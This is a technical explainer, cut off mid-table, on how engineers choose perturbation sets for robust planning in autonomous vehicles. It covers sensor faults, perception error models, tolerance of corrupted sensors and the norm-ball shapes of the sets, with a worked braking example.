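# Choosing adversarial perturbation sets for robust planning in autonomous vehicles

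## The robust planning problem and the sets it needs

An autonomous vehicle chooses its steering and speed from measurements of the road, and those measurements contain errors. Robust planning methods choose actions that stay safe across a range of possible errors, whereas ordinary planning works from one best estimate. Engineers specify this range as a *perturbation set*, which contains the errors or disturbances against which the planner must be safe. The choice of set affects how the vehicle drives. For example, a planner that allows for a 2 m error in the distance to a parked lorry brakes earlier than one that allows for 20 cm.

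Much of the literature describes the set in terms of an imagined *adversary* who knows the real situation and picks the most harmful error in the set. The adversary may represent an actual attacker who interferes with a sensor. It can also represent the worst case of ordinary measurement noise, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. On the road, faults and bad luck are a more common concern than attacks.

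### Where an error can enter

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes driving software as traditionally a chain of modules. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), wheel sensors and satellite positioning. Localisation combines the data with a map to estimate where the vehicle is. Perception detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning then generates a trajectory, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. A small early mistake can grow as it passes down the chain. In an example from *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

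The running example is a car 1.9 m wide that drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) in a lane 3.5 m wide. Its perception software reports a stopped obstacle 40 m ahead. The car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m before braking and 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, so it stops in 26.25 m with 13.75 m to spare. A *nominal planner*, which treats the reported values as exact, plans as if the full 13.75 m were available.

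An error can enter this calculation through the *observed state*, which is what the sensors and perception software report. Only the *true state*, the actual positions and speeds, determines what happens on the road. If the obstacle is actually at 38 m, the car will meet it at 38 m. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), a study of control with learned perception, notes that safety depends on the true state but the controller has only an estimate of it, so acting on the estimate without allowing for its error can break the safety constraint.

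The vehicle's dynamics are another source of error, even when every measurement is right. If a wet road reduces the braking deceleration to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 35.6 m and the margin shrinks to 4.4 m.

The motion of other road users is also uncertain. A cyclist at the kerb 25 m ahead may swing into the lane, and the car cannot stop in 25 m. Zhao and Soatto (2025) warn in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* that learned prediction models underestimate the probability of behaviour such as jaywalking or running a red light, because it is rare and often unlike the training data.

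Research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, treats wrong observations and altered dynamics as different problems. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys both. Zhang and colleagues explain that in the older "robust Markov decision process", the agent sees the true state and the environment responds in the worst way that a given set allows, while in their own model the environment behaves normally and only the observation is wrong. A car on the road faces both problems at once, so *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) puts a worst-case perception error and a worst-case disturbance to the motion into a single model.

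The combination matters because errors add up. Suppose the obstacle is 38 m away, the car is actually travelling at 15.8 m/s, and the wet road allows 4 m/s² of braking. Any one of these errors alone leaves the car more than 4 m to spare. With all three, the car needs 39.1 m to stop and hits the obstacle.

Many newer systems replace part or all of the chain with a single trained network. Tesla's version 12 software, released in 2024, uses one network from camera input to vehicle controls, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Such a network need not represent the distance to an obstacle as a number, which makes it hard to say how wrong that distance may be. Many designs still keep such numbers. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that many influential end-to-end methods retain a structured description of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably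 Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that represents objects and road elements explicitly, partly so that the company can validate safety while the car drives. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. A perturbation set in metres and metres per second could be defined for either the explicit representation or the checking layer.

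### The decision rule

Write *s* for the true state, *ŝ* for the observed state and *a* for an action. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* when the true state is *s*, with higher values better. In reinforcement learning *Q* is the expected total of future rewards; a designer could also use the gap that remains once the car has stopped. Let *U*(*ŝ*) be the perturbation set around the observed state, that is, every true state the planner must allow for after reading *ŝ*. The robust rule is then:

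*a*\* = arg max over *a* of [ min over *s* in *U*(*ŝ*) of *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

For each action, the planner computes the value at every state in the set and keeps the lowest. It then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) defines the robust action this way and approximates it with the CARRL algorithm. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) uses the same rule.

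Two alternatives to robust planning are average-case planning and chance-constrained planning. Average-case planning picks the action with the best expected value. Chance-constrained planning picks the best action among those whose probability of failure stays below a permitted limit.

The example shows how far the three can differ. Suppose the car can either brake at once or hold its speed for another 0.9 s and then brake. Braking late takes a further 13.5 m, so the car stops in time only if the obstacle is at least 39.75 m away. Early braking scores 0. Late braking scores 1 for the time saved if the car stops, or −100 if it hits the obstacle. Suppose also that in one reading out of 200 the obstacle is more than 0.25 m closer than reported, and in rare cases as close as 38.1 m.

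| Rule | What it computes for late braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.495, against 0 | Brake late |
| Failure permitted in 1% of cases | Collision probability 0.5%, within the limit | Brake late |
| Failure permitted in 0.1% of cases | Collision probability 0.5%, over the limit | Brake at once |
| Worst case, set reaching down to 38.1 m | −100, against 0 | Brake at once |

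Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, object to planning for the average case, planning for the worst case, and using chance constraints. They question the average case by asking whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car, on average, does not crash. They object to the worst case because a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". Chance constraints, in their view, suit yes-or-no events such as collisions but ignore how bad the outcome is beyond the threshold, so a bump at walking pace counts the same as a crash at full speed.

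Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, argue for taking the minimum over the set rather than the average, because an average mixes a bad candidate state with harmless ones, while an attacker is free to pick the bad one. This is a good argument for planning against attackers but a weaker one for planning against rain, which doesn't target the worst state. For ordinary faults, the reason to use the minimum is that few engineers know the probability of a rare perception error well enough to put it into an average, and in the example the average-case planner changes its choice once that probability passes about 1%.

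The minimum also has the drawback that it does not depend on how likely each state is. A state inside the set gets full weight, whether it turns up once in 200 readings or once in 200 million, and a state outside the set gets none. Every judgement about likelihood therefore has to go into the choice of *U*(*ŝ*). Zhao and Soatto criticise worst-case planning because it may give normal behaviour little or no weight, and they instead score plans by an average over a mixture of normal and adversarial predictions.

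### Readings and true states are different sets

Sensor specifications and planners look at the same error from opposite ends. A specification starts from the truth: if the obstacle is at 40 m, what might the sensor report? Zhang and colleagues define their set this way, as *B*(*s*), which contains all the observations that the adversary may produce when the true state is *s*. The planner never sees *s*. It starts from the reading and needs every true state that could have produced it:

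*U*(*ŝ*) = all *s* for which *ŝ* lies in *B*(*s*)

A distance sensor with an error of up to 5% of the true distance can read an obstacle at 40 m as anything from 38 to 42 m. But a reading of 40 m fits any true distance from 40 ÷ 1.05 = 38.1 m to 40 ÷ 0.95 = 42.1 m. The intervals differ because the error bound grows with the true distance.

The problem disappears when the *radius* (the number that sets the size of the set) is constant and the error can be equally large in either direction. If the error is at most 2 m either way, a true distance of 40 m gives readings of 38 to 42 m, and a reading of 40 m means a true distance of 38 to 42 m. If the bound is constant but the error is one-sided, the two intervals are mirror images. A sensor that reads up to 2 m too long turns a true distance of 40 m into a reading of 40 to 42 m, whereas a reading of 40 m means a true distance of 38 to 40 m. A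 designer who copied the first interval into the planner would guard against obstacles further away than reported and miss every one that is closer.

Confusing the two sets makes a difference of about 10 cm for the 5% distance sensor, but it becomes dangerous when errors are larger. Suppose the car's speed reading can be wrong by up to 25% of the true speed, far more than the error of a working speedometer. If the designer adds 25% to a reading of 15 m/s, the plan allows for speeds up to 18.75 m/s, at which the car stops in 38.7 m, just short of the obstacle. But a true speed of 20 m/s also fits the reading, since 75% of 20 is 15, and at that speed the car needs 43.3 m to stop.

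Venkatesh and colleagues' agent searches for the worst case among states around the reading. Their proof that this search always includes the true state explicitly assumes a symmetric neighbourhood, which means that if *ŝ* is a possible reading of *s*, then *s* must be a possible reading of *ŝ*. Perception on a real vehicle may not meet this condition. In *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025), the perception error is smaller near the training data, so the neighbourhood's radius varies with the state.

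Some planners work from the start with the possible true states behind a measurement. The planner in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) turns a noisy measurement of another car near an intersection into several hypotheses about that car's true position and speed.

### Too small and too large

*Coverage* is the probability that the real error lies inside the perturbation set. If the set has 99% coverage and the planner finds an action that is safe for every error in it, errors outside the set can cause a collision in at most 1% of cases. The actual figure is usually lower because some errors outside the set are harmless, such as when an obstacle is further away than the set allowed. *Conservatism* is the performance lost by guarding against errors that do not occur. Enlarging the set raises coverage and usually raises conservatism too.

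A perturbation set that is too small can cause a collision. If the designer assumes a radius of 0.2 m, the planner uses a minimum obstacle distance of 39.8 m and classifies late braking as safe. The true distance is 38.1 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h even though the planner applied the robust rule correctly.

Suppose the radius is 14 m. The obstacle might then be 26 m away, and the car needs 26.25 m to stop even if it brakes at once. Every action that stays in the lane has a collision as its worst case, and if *Q* scores all collisions alike, hard braking and carrying on have the same worst-case value. To keep a safe action available, the car has to slow down beforehand. With a radius of 30 m, it could approach at no more than 8.4 m/s, and if the real error never exceeds 2 m, slowing from 15 m/s is unnecessarily conservative.

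Experiments on machines other than cars show both failures. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) simulated a drone flying past an obstacle, with a safety filter that corrects dangerous commands, and ran 1,000 flights per setting. With a filter that treated the position estimate as exact, the drone collided in 0.1% of flights under a small error bound and in 17.7% when the bound was three times as large. With another filter, which allowed only commands that were safe for every state in the set, the drone never collided, but 3.0% and 2.0% of flights at the two error bounds ran out of time. Rober and colleagues trace the delays of such filters to ambiguity about which way to steer round the obstacle. In tests on a real four-legged robot, the first filter failed to prevent a collision in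 three runs out of ten.

Everett and colleagues varied the planner's radius separately from the adversary's in a simulation of a robot among pedestrians. Increasing the planner's radius reduced collisions, but beyond about 0.2 the reward fell sharply. At 2.0 the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though its readings were exact. This failure came partly from the learned values, which become unreliable in positions far from the training data, and not only from the size of the set.

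Venkatesh and colleagues report a starker case, on a simulated five-by-five grid with a bomb in one cell. Their agent allowed for an error of one cell in its position reading. With no attacker and exact readings, it wandered until the 1,000-step limit in 69.7% of runs, although it usually reached the goal with the same learned values when it trusted its reading. They note that in earlier tests on the video game Pong, the rule lowered the score only slightly, from 21 points to 19.9, and suggest that one cell is a large error on such a small map.

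The car has the same problem in its narrow direction, sideways. A 1 m allowance for the distance ahead takes up 7% of the 13.75 m margin. But a car in the centre of the lane has only 0.8 m on each side, so with a 1 m allowance for lateral position, the planner cannot find anywhere in the lane where the car is certain to be inside the lines.

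## Listing the errors and sensor faults the set must cover

A car may need to allow for 10 cm of sideways error or 1 m, depending on what its sensors can get wrong. No planner can guard against every sensor reporting arbitrary values at once, so a designer lists the possible faults and finds a limit for each. The limit may apply to the size of an error, how fast it changes, or how many sensors are faulty at the same time.

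### Sensor faults and the limits that fit them

Noise is the scatter between repeated readings of the same thing. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on a new driving dataset, lists the specifications of a research car's sensors. The car's long-range radar has an angular accuracy of ±0.1°, which is about 7 cm sideways at 40 m, and a range resolution of 0.22 m. Resolution is the smallest gap at which the radar can separate two objects, so it is only a rough guide to the error in a single distance reading. The positioning units measure speed to within 2 or 3 cm/s. A bound on magnitude suits noise, but a few readings will fall outside any bound if the noise follows the usual Gaussian model, which has no largest value.

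According to *MVSim-SLAM-Bench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for positioning and mapping software, lidar precision falls as distance increases and as the beam meets a surface more obliquely. Oblique surfaces also bias the reading. When a beam straddles the edge of an object, the sensor can produce a point in the empty space between the object and the background. A bound on lidar error should therefore vary with distance and angle, and stray points at edges need separate treatment.

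Bias is an error that stays the same from one reading to the next, so averaging does not remove it. Careful calibration removes most of it. In *V2X-Radar* (2024), another driving dataset, lidar and radar placed the same reflectors 2.23 to 2.35 cm apart on average, and lidar points projected into the camera image landed 0.26 to 0.33 pixels from their targets. These figures describe newly calibrated sensors, but calibration can change in use. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of camera, lidar and radar faults, draws on studies of lidar calibration over temperature and lifetime and of radar misalignment. In *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025), a full-size race car tracked another car with a constant error along the direction of travel, which the researchers traced to miscalibration. A bound on magnitude covers bias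 too, and a designer can narrow the set further by requiring the error to stay constant over time.

Drift is an error that builds up as software estimates position by adding up inertial sensors' measurements of acceleration and rotation. Suppose the car enters a tunnel and loses satellite positioning while its speed estimate is wrong by 3 cm/s and its heading by 0.2°, both within the accuracy that *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* lists. If both errors persist for 10 s while the car travels 150 m, its estimated position will be off by 0.3 m along the road and 150 × sin 0.2° = 0.52 m to the side. A bound on the rate of change fits drift well because the set can grow with the error, here by about 5 cm per second sideways, and shrink when the car gets a new position fix. A fixed bound on magnitude would have to cover the error at the end of the longest tunnel, even when the car is on an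 open road.

Satellite positioning can also get worse abruptly. The same specifications give a horizontal accuracy of 0.6 cm with correction signals from a ground station and 1.2 m without them. The car has 0.8 m of clearance on each side in its lane, so without corrections satellite positioning is too inaccurate for lane keeping. The bound on position error can depend on whether corrections are arriving, so the planner doesn't have to allow for 1.2 m all the time.

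Cameras and lidar can fill the gap by recognising landmarks. *Pole-based Vehicle Localization with Vector Maps* (2024) matched roadside poles to a map, and on one test drive the front colour camera brought the average position error below 40 cm. Matching a pole to the wrong one on the map caused larger errors, so the 40 cm average is too small to serve as a bound.

Delay causes an error that depends on speed. At 15 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.1 s old overstates the gap to a stopped obstacle by 1.5 m. While the car approaches, this error always has the same sign, so the set can be one-sided, with a radius equal to the closing speed times the longest delay. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), an overview of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machines, notes that interference with the timing of sensor data can destabilise a vehicle's path if the delays violate the controller's design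 assumptions.

A frozen sensor repeats its last value. In the example, the error then grows by 15 m every second, which gives a bound on the error's rate of change. Software can cap the error by discarding old readings, and an age limit of 0.2 s keeps it to 3 m. If the sensor puts a new time stamp on the old value, this check fails and the designer has to treat the sensor as one that may report anything.

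During a dropout, no reading arrives. The software can carry its last estimate forward, and the error then grows no faster than the scene can change.

A missed object is a worse problem because perception shows an empty road, and the error can't be measured as a distance. If one sensor misses the obstacle and others detect it, a bound on the number of faulty sensors covers this. If every sensor misses it, the designer needs a bound on how long they miss it. In the example, the car uses up its 13.75 m margin in 0.92 s.

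Phantom objects are the reverse fault, and either stray lidar points or an attacker can cause them. They mainly reduce performance, although braking hard for one may cause a rear-end collision. If other sensors detect no object, a bound on the number of faulty sensors also covers this fault.

Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals on purpose. *Systemization of Knowledge* describes lidar spoofing that adds false obstacles and radar jamming that disrupts speed estimates. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) lists reported attacks on a drone's satellite positioning, a vehicle's speed sensor and a robot's inertial sensors. An attacker can choose the size of the error, so *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) sets no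 bound on it and limits only the number of sensors the attacker controls.

### Perception error models

Perception software adds errors of its own to those of the sensors. A *perception error model* describes the combined result without simulating each sensor:

perceived world = true world + error

The world here is a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a size. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik et al., 2020) distinguishes four kinds of error: missed objects, phantom objects, wrong classes and wrong values for properties such as position. The plus sign therefore doesn't always mean numerical addition, since an error can remove an object from the list or add one.

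Their model describes how errors develop over time, because a system that has just lost an object may go on missing it. The error also depends on the zone around the vehicle, defined by distance and by which sensors cover it, and on conditions such as fog and light, since low sun can blind a camera.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of this kind to recorded data. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on 1,000 scenes of 20 s each from the public nuScenes dataset, and compared its output with the dataset's annotations. They divided the surroundings into cells 30° wide and 10 m deep and sorted objects by how much of each was visible. Each combination of cell and visibility has seven parameters. Two describe a Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting an object in one frame depends on whether the software detected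 it in the frame before. The other five are the average and spread of the position error in both distance and angle, and the correlation between the distance and angle errors.

A perturbation set taken from such a model understates distance errors, because the software matched a detection to a real object only if the two were within 10 m of each other. An obstacle at 40 m that perception reported at 55 m would therefore be recorded as a missed object instead of a 15 m error. The fitted model also generates no phantom objects, so a designer has to add those separately.

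The team then used the model in a driving simulator, with 500 runs for each combination of sensors and traffic scenario. The camera-only car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs and within 1 m of a slower car ahead in 61.6%. The car never came that close with lidar alone or with camera, lidar and radar together. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, and the researchers attribute the close approaches to its large position errors.

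In the 2020 study's simulations of following another car, by contrast, success rose with the share of frames in which perception detected that car, but only up to about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered more. When a pedestrian was in the road, position noise of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5° of angle made little difference. The two results may differ because the 2020 noise averaged zero and changed independently from frame to frame, whereas the fitted camera model also allows a constant offset. The 2020 study also assumed its error sizes rather than measuring them.

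Another test in the 2020 study shows why a set should cover more than position errors. The simulated perception software detected a jaywalker in every frame but sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. When it lost track in about half the frames, it could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. The researchers compare this failure to the fatal collision between an experimental vehicle and a pedestrian in March 2018.

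To turn a perception error model's probabilities into a perturbation set with a definite boundary, the designer cuts off each distribution at some radius and sets the longest permitted gap in detection. The resulting set can be narrow for a fully visible car 10 m ahead and wide for a half-hidden one at 60 m.

### Jumps, noise and bias in one control loop

A list of separate faults does not show how they affect a moving car in combination. Two papers from the same group at Loughborough University study this for a car that follows another. Both treat maintaining the distance between the cars as a control problem, in which the following car repeatedly corrects its speed using its perception system's output.

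Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, combine missed detections, noise and bias:

*x*(*t*+1) = *A* *x*(*t*) + *B* *u*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C*ᵢ *x*(*t*) + *D*ᵢ *w*(*t*) + *E*ᵢ *v*(*t*)

Here *x* contains the error in the gap and the difference in speed, *u* is the acceleration command, and *y* is the perception output. The index *i* is 1 when perception detects the car ahead and 0 when it misses the car, and it follows a Markov chain. In the missed state, the distance reading disappears but the speed reading remains. The term *w* is Gaussian noise. The bias *v* may take any value up to a fixed limit, so it is the only one of the three errors that forms a perturbation set in the strict sense.

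The controller multiplies the reading by a gain *K*ᵢ, which also switches with *i*. Write *M*ᵢ = *A* + *B* *K*ᵢ *C*ᵢ for the combined effect of car and controller over one step, and *p*ᵢⱼ for the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*. The loop is stable if positive definite matrices *P*ᵢ exist such that, for each *i*,

Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ *M*ᵢᵀ *P*ⱼ *M*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ < 0

Each *P*ᵢ defines a weighted square of the following error. The condition requires this square to shrink on average from one step to the next, apart from what noise and bias add. If the condition holds, the expected squared error eventually stays below a finite limit. A further theorem bounds the running total of squared following errors and control effort by a constant plus a multiple of the total noise and bias.

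The companion paper, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), works in continuous time and leaves out the bias. It proves a similar stability condition and gives an explicit bound on the long-run squared error. The controller cannot correct the gap while perception misses the car ahead, but the loop can still be stable overall if perception recovers soon enough.

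These are guarantees about averages. If the expected squared error in the gap is 1 m², the probability of a 5 m error at a given moment could be as high as 1 in 25, and 5 m is the whole gap the simulated cars tried to keep. A robust planner's guarantee covers every error in the set, but it requires a bound on every error.

In simulations, the new controllers did better than standard ones. The first paper compared its controllers with the intelligent driver model, a common car-following rule, over 200 runs in which perception missed the car ahead about 40% of the time. The rule failed to settle, and some runs ended in collisions. The companion paper ran 500 simulations per method. When perception missed the car ahead about 43% of the time and that car kept changing speed, only the paper's own controller kept the gap stable.

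The conditions were mild in some respects. The bias in the first paper was 1 cm, and perception recovered after 0.03 s on average. Gaps in the second lasted 0.25 s on average. Both controllers also need to know when perception is missing the car ahead. They could plausibly know this about a car they are already following, but not about an obstacle that perception has never detected. The companion paper acknowledges that it takes the switching rates and noise levels as known, although weather, traffic and light can change them.

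### Letting a few sensors report anything

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle as 40.2, 39.8 and 55 m. The mean is 45 m, about 5 m too far if the first two are right. The median is 40.2 m.

If the designer describes the fault only by its magnitude, the bound must be about 15 m to include the third sensor's error. A 15 m radius around the median includes distances as short as 25.2 m, which is less than the car's stopping distance, even though two of the sensors measure the obstacle at about 40 m.

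Limiting the number of faulty sensors gives a much smaller set. If at most one sensor is faulty and the others are accurate to 0.5 m, the true distance must lie within 0.5 m of at least two readings. The first reading allows 39.7 to 40.7 m and the second allows 39.3 to 40.3 m. These ranges overlap between 39.7 and 40.3 m, and the third sensor's range overlaps with neither, so the set is 60 cm wide. It would stay the same if the third sensor reported 500 m. The median is reliable for a similar reason, because it always lies within the range of the two healthy readings, whichever sensor is faulty.

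If up to *k* of *p* sensors can report any value, the set contains every state that agrees with at least *p* − *k* of the readings. For example, if two sensors read 40.2 m and 55 m and one of them may be faulty, the set consists of two separate intervals, one around each reading. The planner cannot determine which interval contains the true value, so its plan has to be safe for both.

Fawzi and colleagues give the exact condition for recovering the state of a noiseless linear system when the same unknown sensors, at most *k* of them, stay corrupted throughout. A series of readings determines the state if and only if, for any two different states, more than 2*k* sensors would each give a different reading at some point in the series. To show why 2*k* sensors are not enough, the proof supposes that only 2*k* sensors would read differently in states *a* and *b*. Half of them give the readings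 expected in state *a*, and the other half give those expected in state *b*. The data then fit state *a* if the second half is corrupted and state *b* if the first half is, so no calculation can determine which state is correct.

The three distance sensors in the example can tolerate one fault because all three respond to any change in distance, and three is more than twice the number of faults. Two sensors can tolerate none. The number of tolerable faults is always less than half the number of sensors, a rule that *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) repeats. For almost all linear systems, the limit is one fault with three or four sensors and two with five. The sensors can measure different quantities, because a difference in speed, for example, shows up in position readings a moment later.

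Recovering the state means searching for the smallest group of faulty sensors that explains the data, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues instead solve an easier problem, minimising the sum of absolute differences between the readings and the estimate. When several sensors each measure the same distance once, the solution is the median of their readings.

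Real sensors have noise, which makes small falsifications hard to spot. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) considers three sensors, one of which an attacker controls. The two good sensors would agree exactly without noise, but noise makes them differ slightly, and a careful attacker can stay within that difference. The paper shows how to find two sensors that still give a reliable estimate.

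Tan and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear systems and connect it to a safety filter that changes each command as little as safety allows. If the vehicle can work out its state after losing any 2*k* sensors, only one state fits the data. If it can tolerate losing any *k* sensors but not any 2*k*, a finite number of states may fit, including the true one, and the filter allows only commands that are safe for all of them. With small modelling errors, the states that fit in the 2*k* case lie within 4δ of the true state, where δ is the accuracy that uncorrupted sensors would give.

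The filter was tested on a simulated wheeled robot with five sensors, two of them spoofed to suggest a false heading. The robot stayed within its permitted band with the filter but left it when the filter was off. The guarantee depends on the filter always finding a command that suits every state on the list. If one state calls for steering left and another for steering right, there may be no such command. For linear systems, *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions under which designers can work out a safe region in advance.

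On a road vehicle, the weakest assumption is probably the limit on the number of faulty sensors. Fog can degrade every camera and lidar on the car at once. Low sun may blind one camera and then another as the car turns, but *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025), like Fawzi and colleagues, assumes that the set of faulty sensors does not change. A designer should therefore count independent causes of failure as well as individual sensors.

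### Screening errors by their effect on the plan

Many of the errors listed so far make no difference to what the car does. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) offers a way to separate those that do. For an average-case planner, it splits any perception error into a *planning-critical* part, which changes the difference in expected value between the best action and an alternative, and a *planning-invariant* part, which does not.

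In their example, a car 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road 6 m wide, with a traffic cone somewhere ahead. Hitting the cone scores −10, braking hard scores −5, and driving past scores 0. The cone is 2 to 3 m left of the centre line, so driving on is better than braking by 5 points. If the perception system places the cone 2 m too far right, at 0 to 1 m left of the centre line, driving on appears to score −10 and braking appears better by 5 points.

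A larger error can be harmless. If perception had placed the same cone 2 to 3 m right of the centre, it would have been off by 5 m, but the car would still have driven past. An error's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs in the set.

Li and Yang also removed a stationary vehicle from the perception output of a car travelling at 14 m/s. The car needed about 30 m to stop, and their measure rated a miss at 30 m as worse than one at 20 m, because detection at 30 m would just have prevented a collision that was unavoidable at 20 m even with perfect perception. The ranking depends on how the planner scores collisions. A score that took impact speed into account might rank the misses differently, since a car that detects the obstacle at 20 m can still slow down before it hits.

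Ten drivers judged 258 pairs of scenarios in which the paper's measure disagreed with one of three other measures about which error was worse. The drivers sided with the paper's measure in 61% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the rival measure. According to the paper, the results hold only for the planner in use.

A designer can screen errors for a perturbation set by running the planner with and without each error and keeping those that change the chosen action or make it unsafe. The result applies only to the manoeuvre tested. For example, an error in the position of a car behind may not affect braking but can be critical for a lane change.

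### An error table for the running example

The table applies this to the car at 15 m/s with an obstacle reported 40 m ahead. Braking at once leaves 13.75 m to spare, and braking 0.9 s later leaves 0.25 m. Sizes marked "specified" come from *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, and the others are illustrative assumptions.

| Error | Size | Consequence | Type of limit | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
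| Radar distance too long | 0.22 m (specified resolution) | 0.22 m less room | Magnitude | None alone; late braking keeps 0.03 m |
| Speed reading too low | 0.03 m/s (specified) | 0.12 m longer to stop when braking late | Magnitude | None alone; late braking keeps 0.13 m |
| Delayed distance reading | 0.1 s | 1.5 m less room | Magnitude, one-sided | Rules out late braking |
| Frozen distance reading | 0.5 s | 7.5 m less room | Rate of change, 15 m/s | Rules out late braking; braking at once keeps 6.25 m |
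| One of three distance sensors faulty | Any value; the other two within 0.5 m | Median up to 0.5 m too long | Number of faulty sensors | Rules out late braking |
| Obstacle missed by every sensor | 1 s | 15 m less room | Duration | Collision unless the car approaches more slowly |
| Phantom obstacle from one of three sensors | Reported at 20 m | Emergency braking if the planner trusts it | Number of faulty sensors | None if the other two sensors outvote it |
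| Satellite position without corrections | 1.2 m sideways (specified) | More than the 0.8 m on each side | Magnitude, depending on signal | Lane keeping needs another sensor |
| Drift after 10 s without satellites | 0.52 m sideways (from specified heading accuracy) | 0.28 m left on each side | Rate of change, 5 cm/s | Needs a new position fix within about 15 s |
| Car behind misplaced | 2 m | None for stopping | Magnitude | None until the car considers a lane change |

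Neither of the first two errors changes the plan on its own. Together they use up 0.34 m, more than the 0.25 m that late braking leaves, and the car hits the obstacle. A designer who tested each error separately would have removed both from the set, so designers have to test errors in combination when screening them.

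## Choosing the shape of the set

The radii of a perturbation set limit each error separately. The shape of the set determines which combinations of errors the planner guards against, such as a radar error and a speed error that are each harmless alone but together make late braking unsafe.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and diamonds

Let *e*ᵢ be the error in variable *i* (the true value minus the reported one) and *r*ᵢ the radius for that variable. The most common shapes are *norm balls*, which contain all points within a given distance of a centre. They measure distance differently:

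Box (maximum norm): the largest |*e*ᵢ| ÷ *r*ᵢ is at most 1

Ellipsoid (Euclidean norm): Σ (*e*ᵢ ÷ *r*ᵢ)² ≤ 1

Diamond (sum norm): Σ |*e*ᵢ| ÷ *r*ᵢ ≤ 1

The box, ellipse and diamond all allow one variable to err by its full radius if the others are exact. Suppose the radii are 1 m for the gap to the obstacle and 0.5 m/s for the speed. The box allows both errors to reach their full radii at once. If the errors grow in proportion to their radii, the ellipse caps them at 71% of those radii and the diamond at 50%. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a structural engineering paper, calls the box the most conservative of these sets because it does not restrict combinations.

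The variables in a car's state have different units, so each needs its own radius. A single radius of 1 would allow errors of 1 m in position, 1 m/s in speed and 1 radian (57°) in heading, and no plan is safe if the heading may be that wrong. Everett and colleagues note that a single radius makes sense for images, where all pixels share one scale. For other inputs, a single radius can be needlessly conservative, since the planner may know some of those inputs exactly.

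### The cost of a shape

If the car brakes at once, its margin is the gap *d* minus the stopping distance, or *d* − 0.5*v* − *v*²/12. At 15 m/s, one more metre of gap adds 1 m to the margin, and one more metre per second of speed subtracts 0.5 + 15/6 = 3 m. The gradient *c* of the margin with respect to (gap, speed) is therefore (1, −3).

For small errors, the margin changes by Σ *c*ᵢ*e*ᵢ. Writing *e*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ*y*ᵢ turns the set into a ball of radius 1, and the worst loss is

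max over ‖*y*‖ ≤ 1 of Σ *r*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = ‖(*r*₁*c*₁, …, *r*ₙ*c*ₙ)‖\*

The star marks the *dual norm*, which is defined as this maximum. If all variables share one radius *r*, the loss is *r* times the dual norm of *c*. In a box, every error can reach its limit at once, so the losses add up and the dual norm is the sum norm. In a diamond, the errors share one limit on their total, and the loss is greatest when a single variable takes all of it, so the dual norm is the maximum norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual.

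| Set | Calculation | Worst loss | Where the worst case lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 + 1.5 | 2.5 m | Gap 1 m shorter, speed 0.5 m/s higher |
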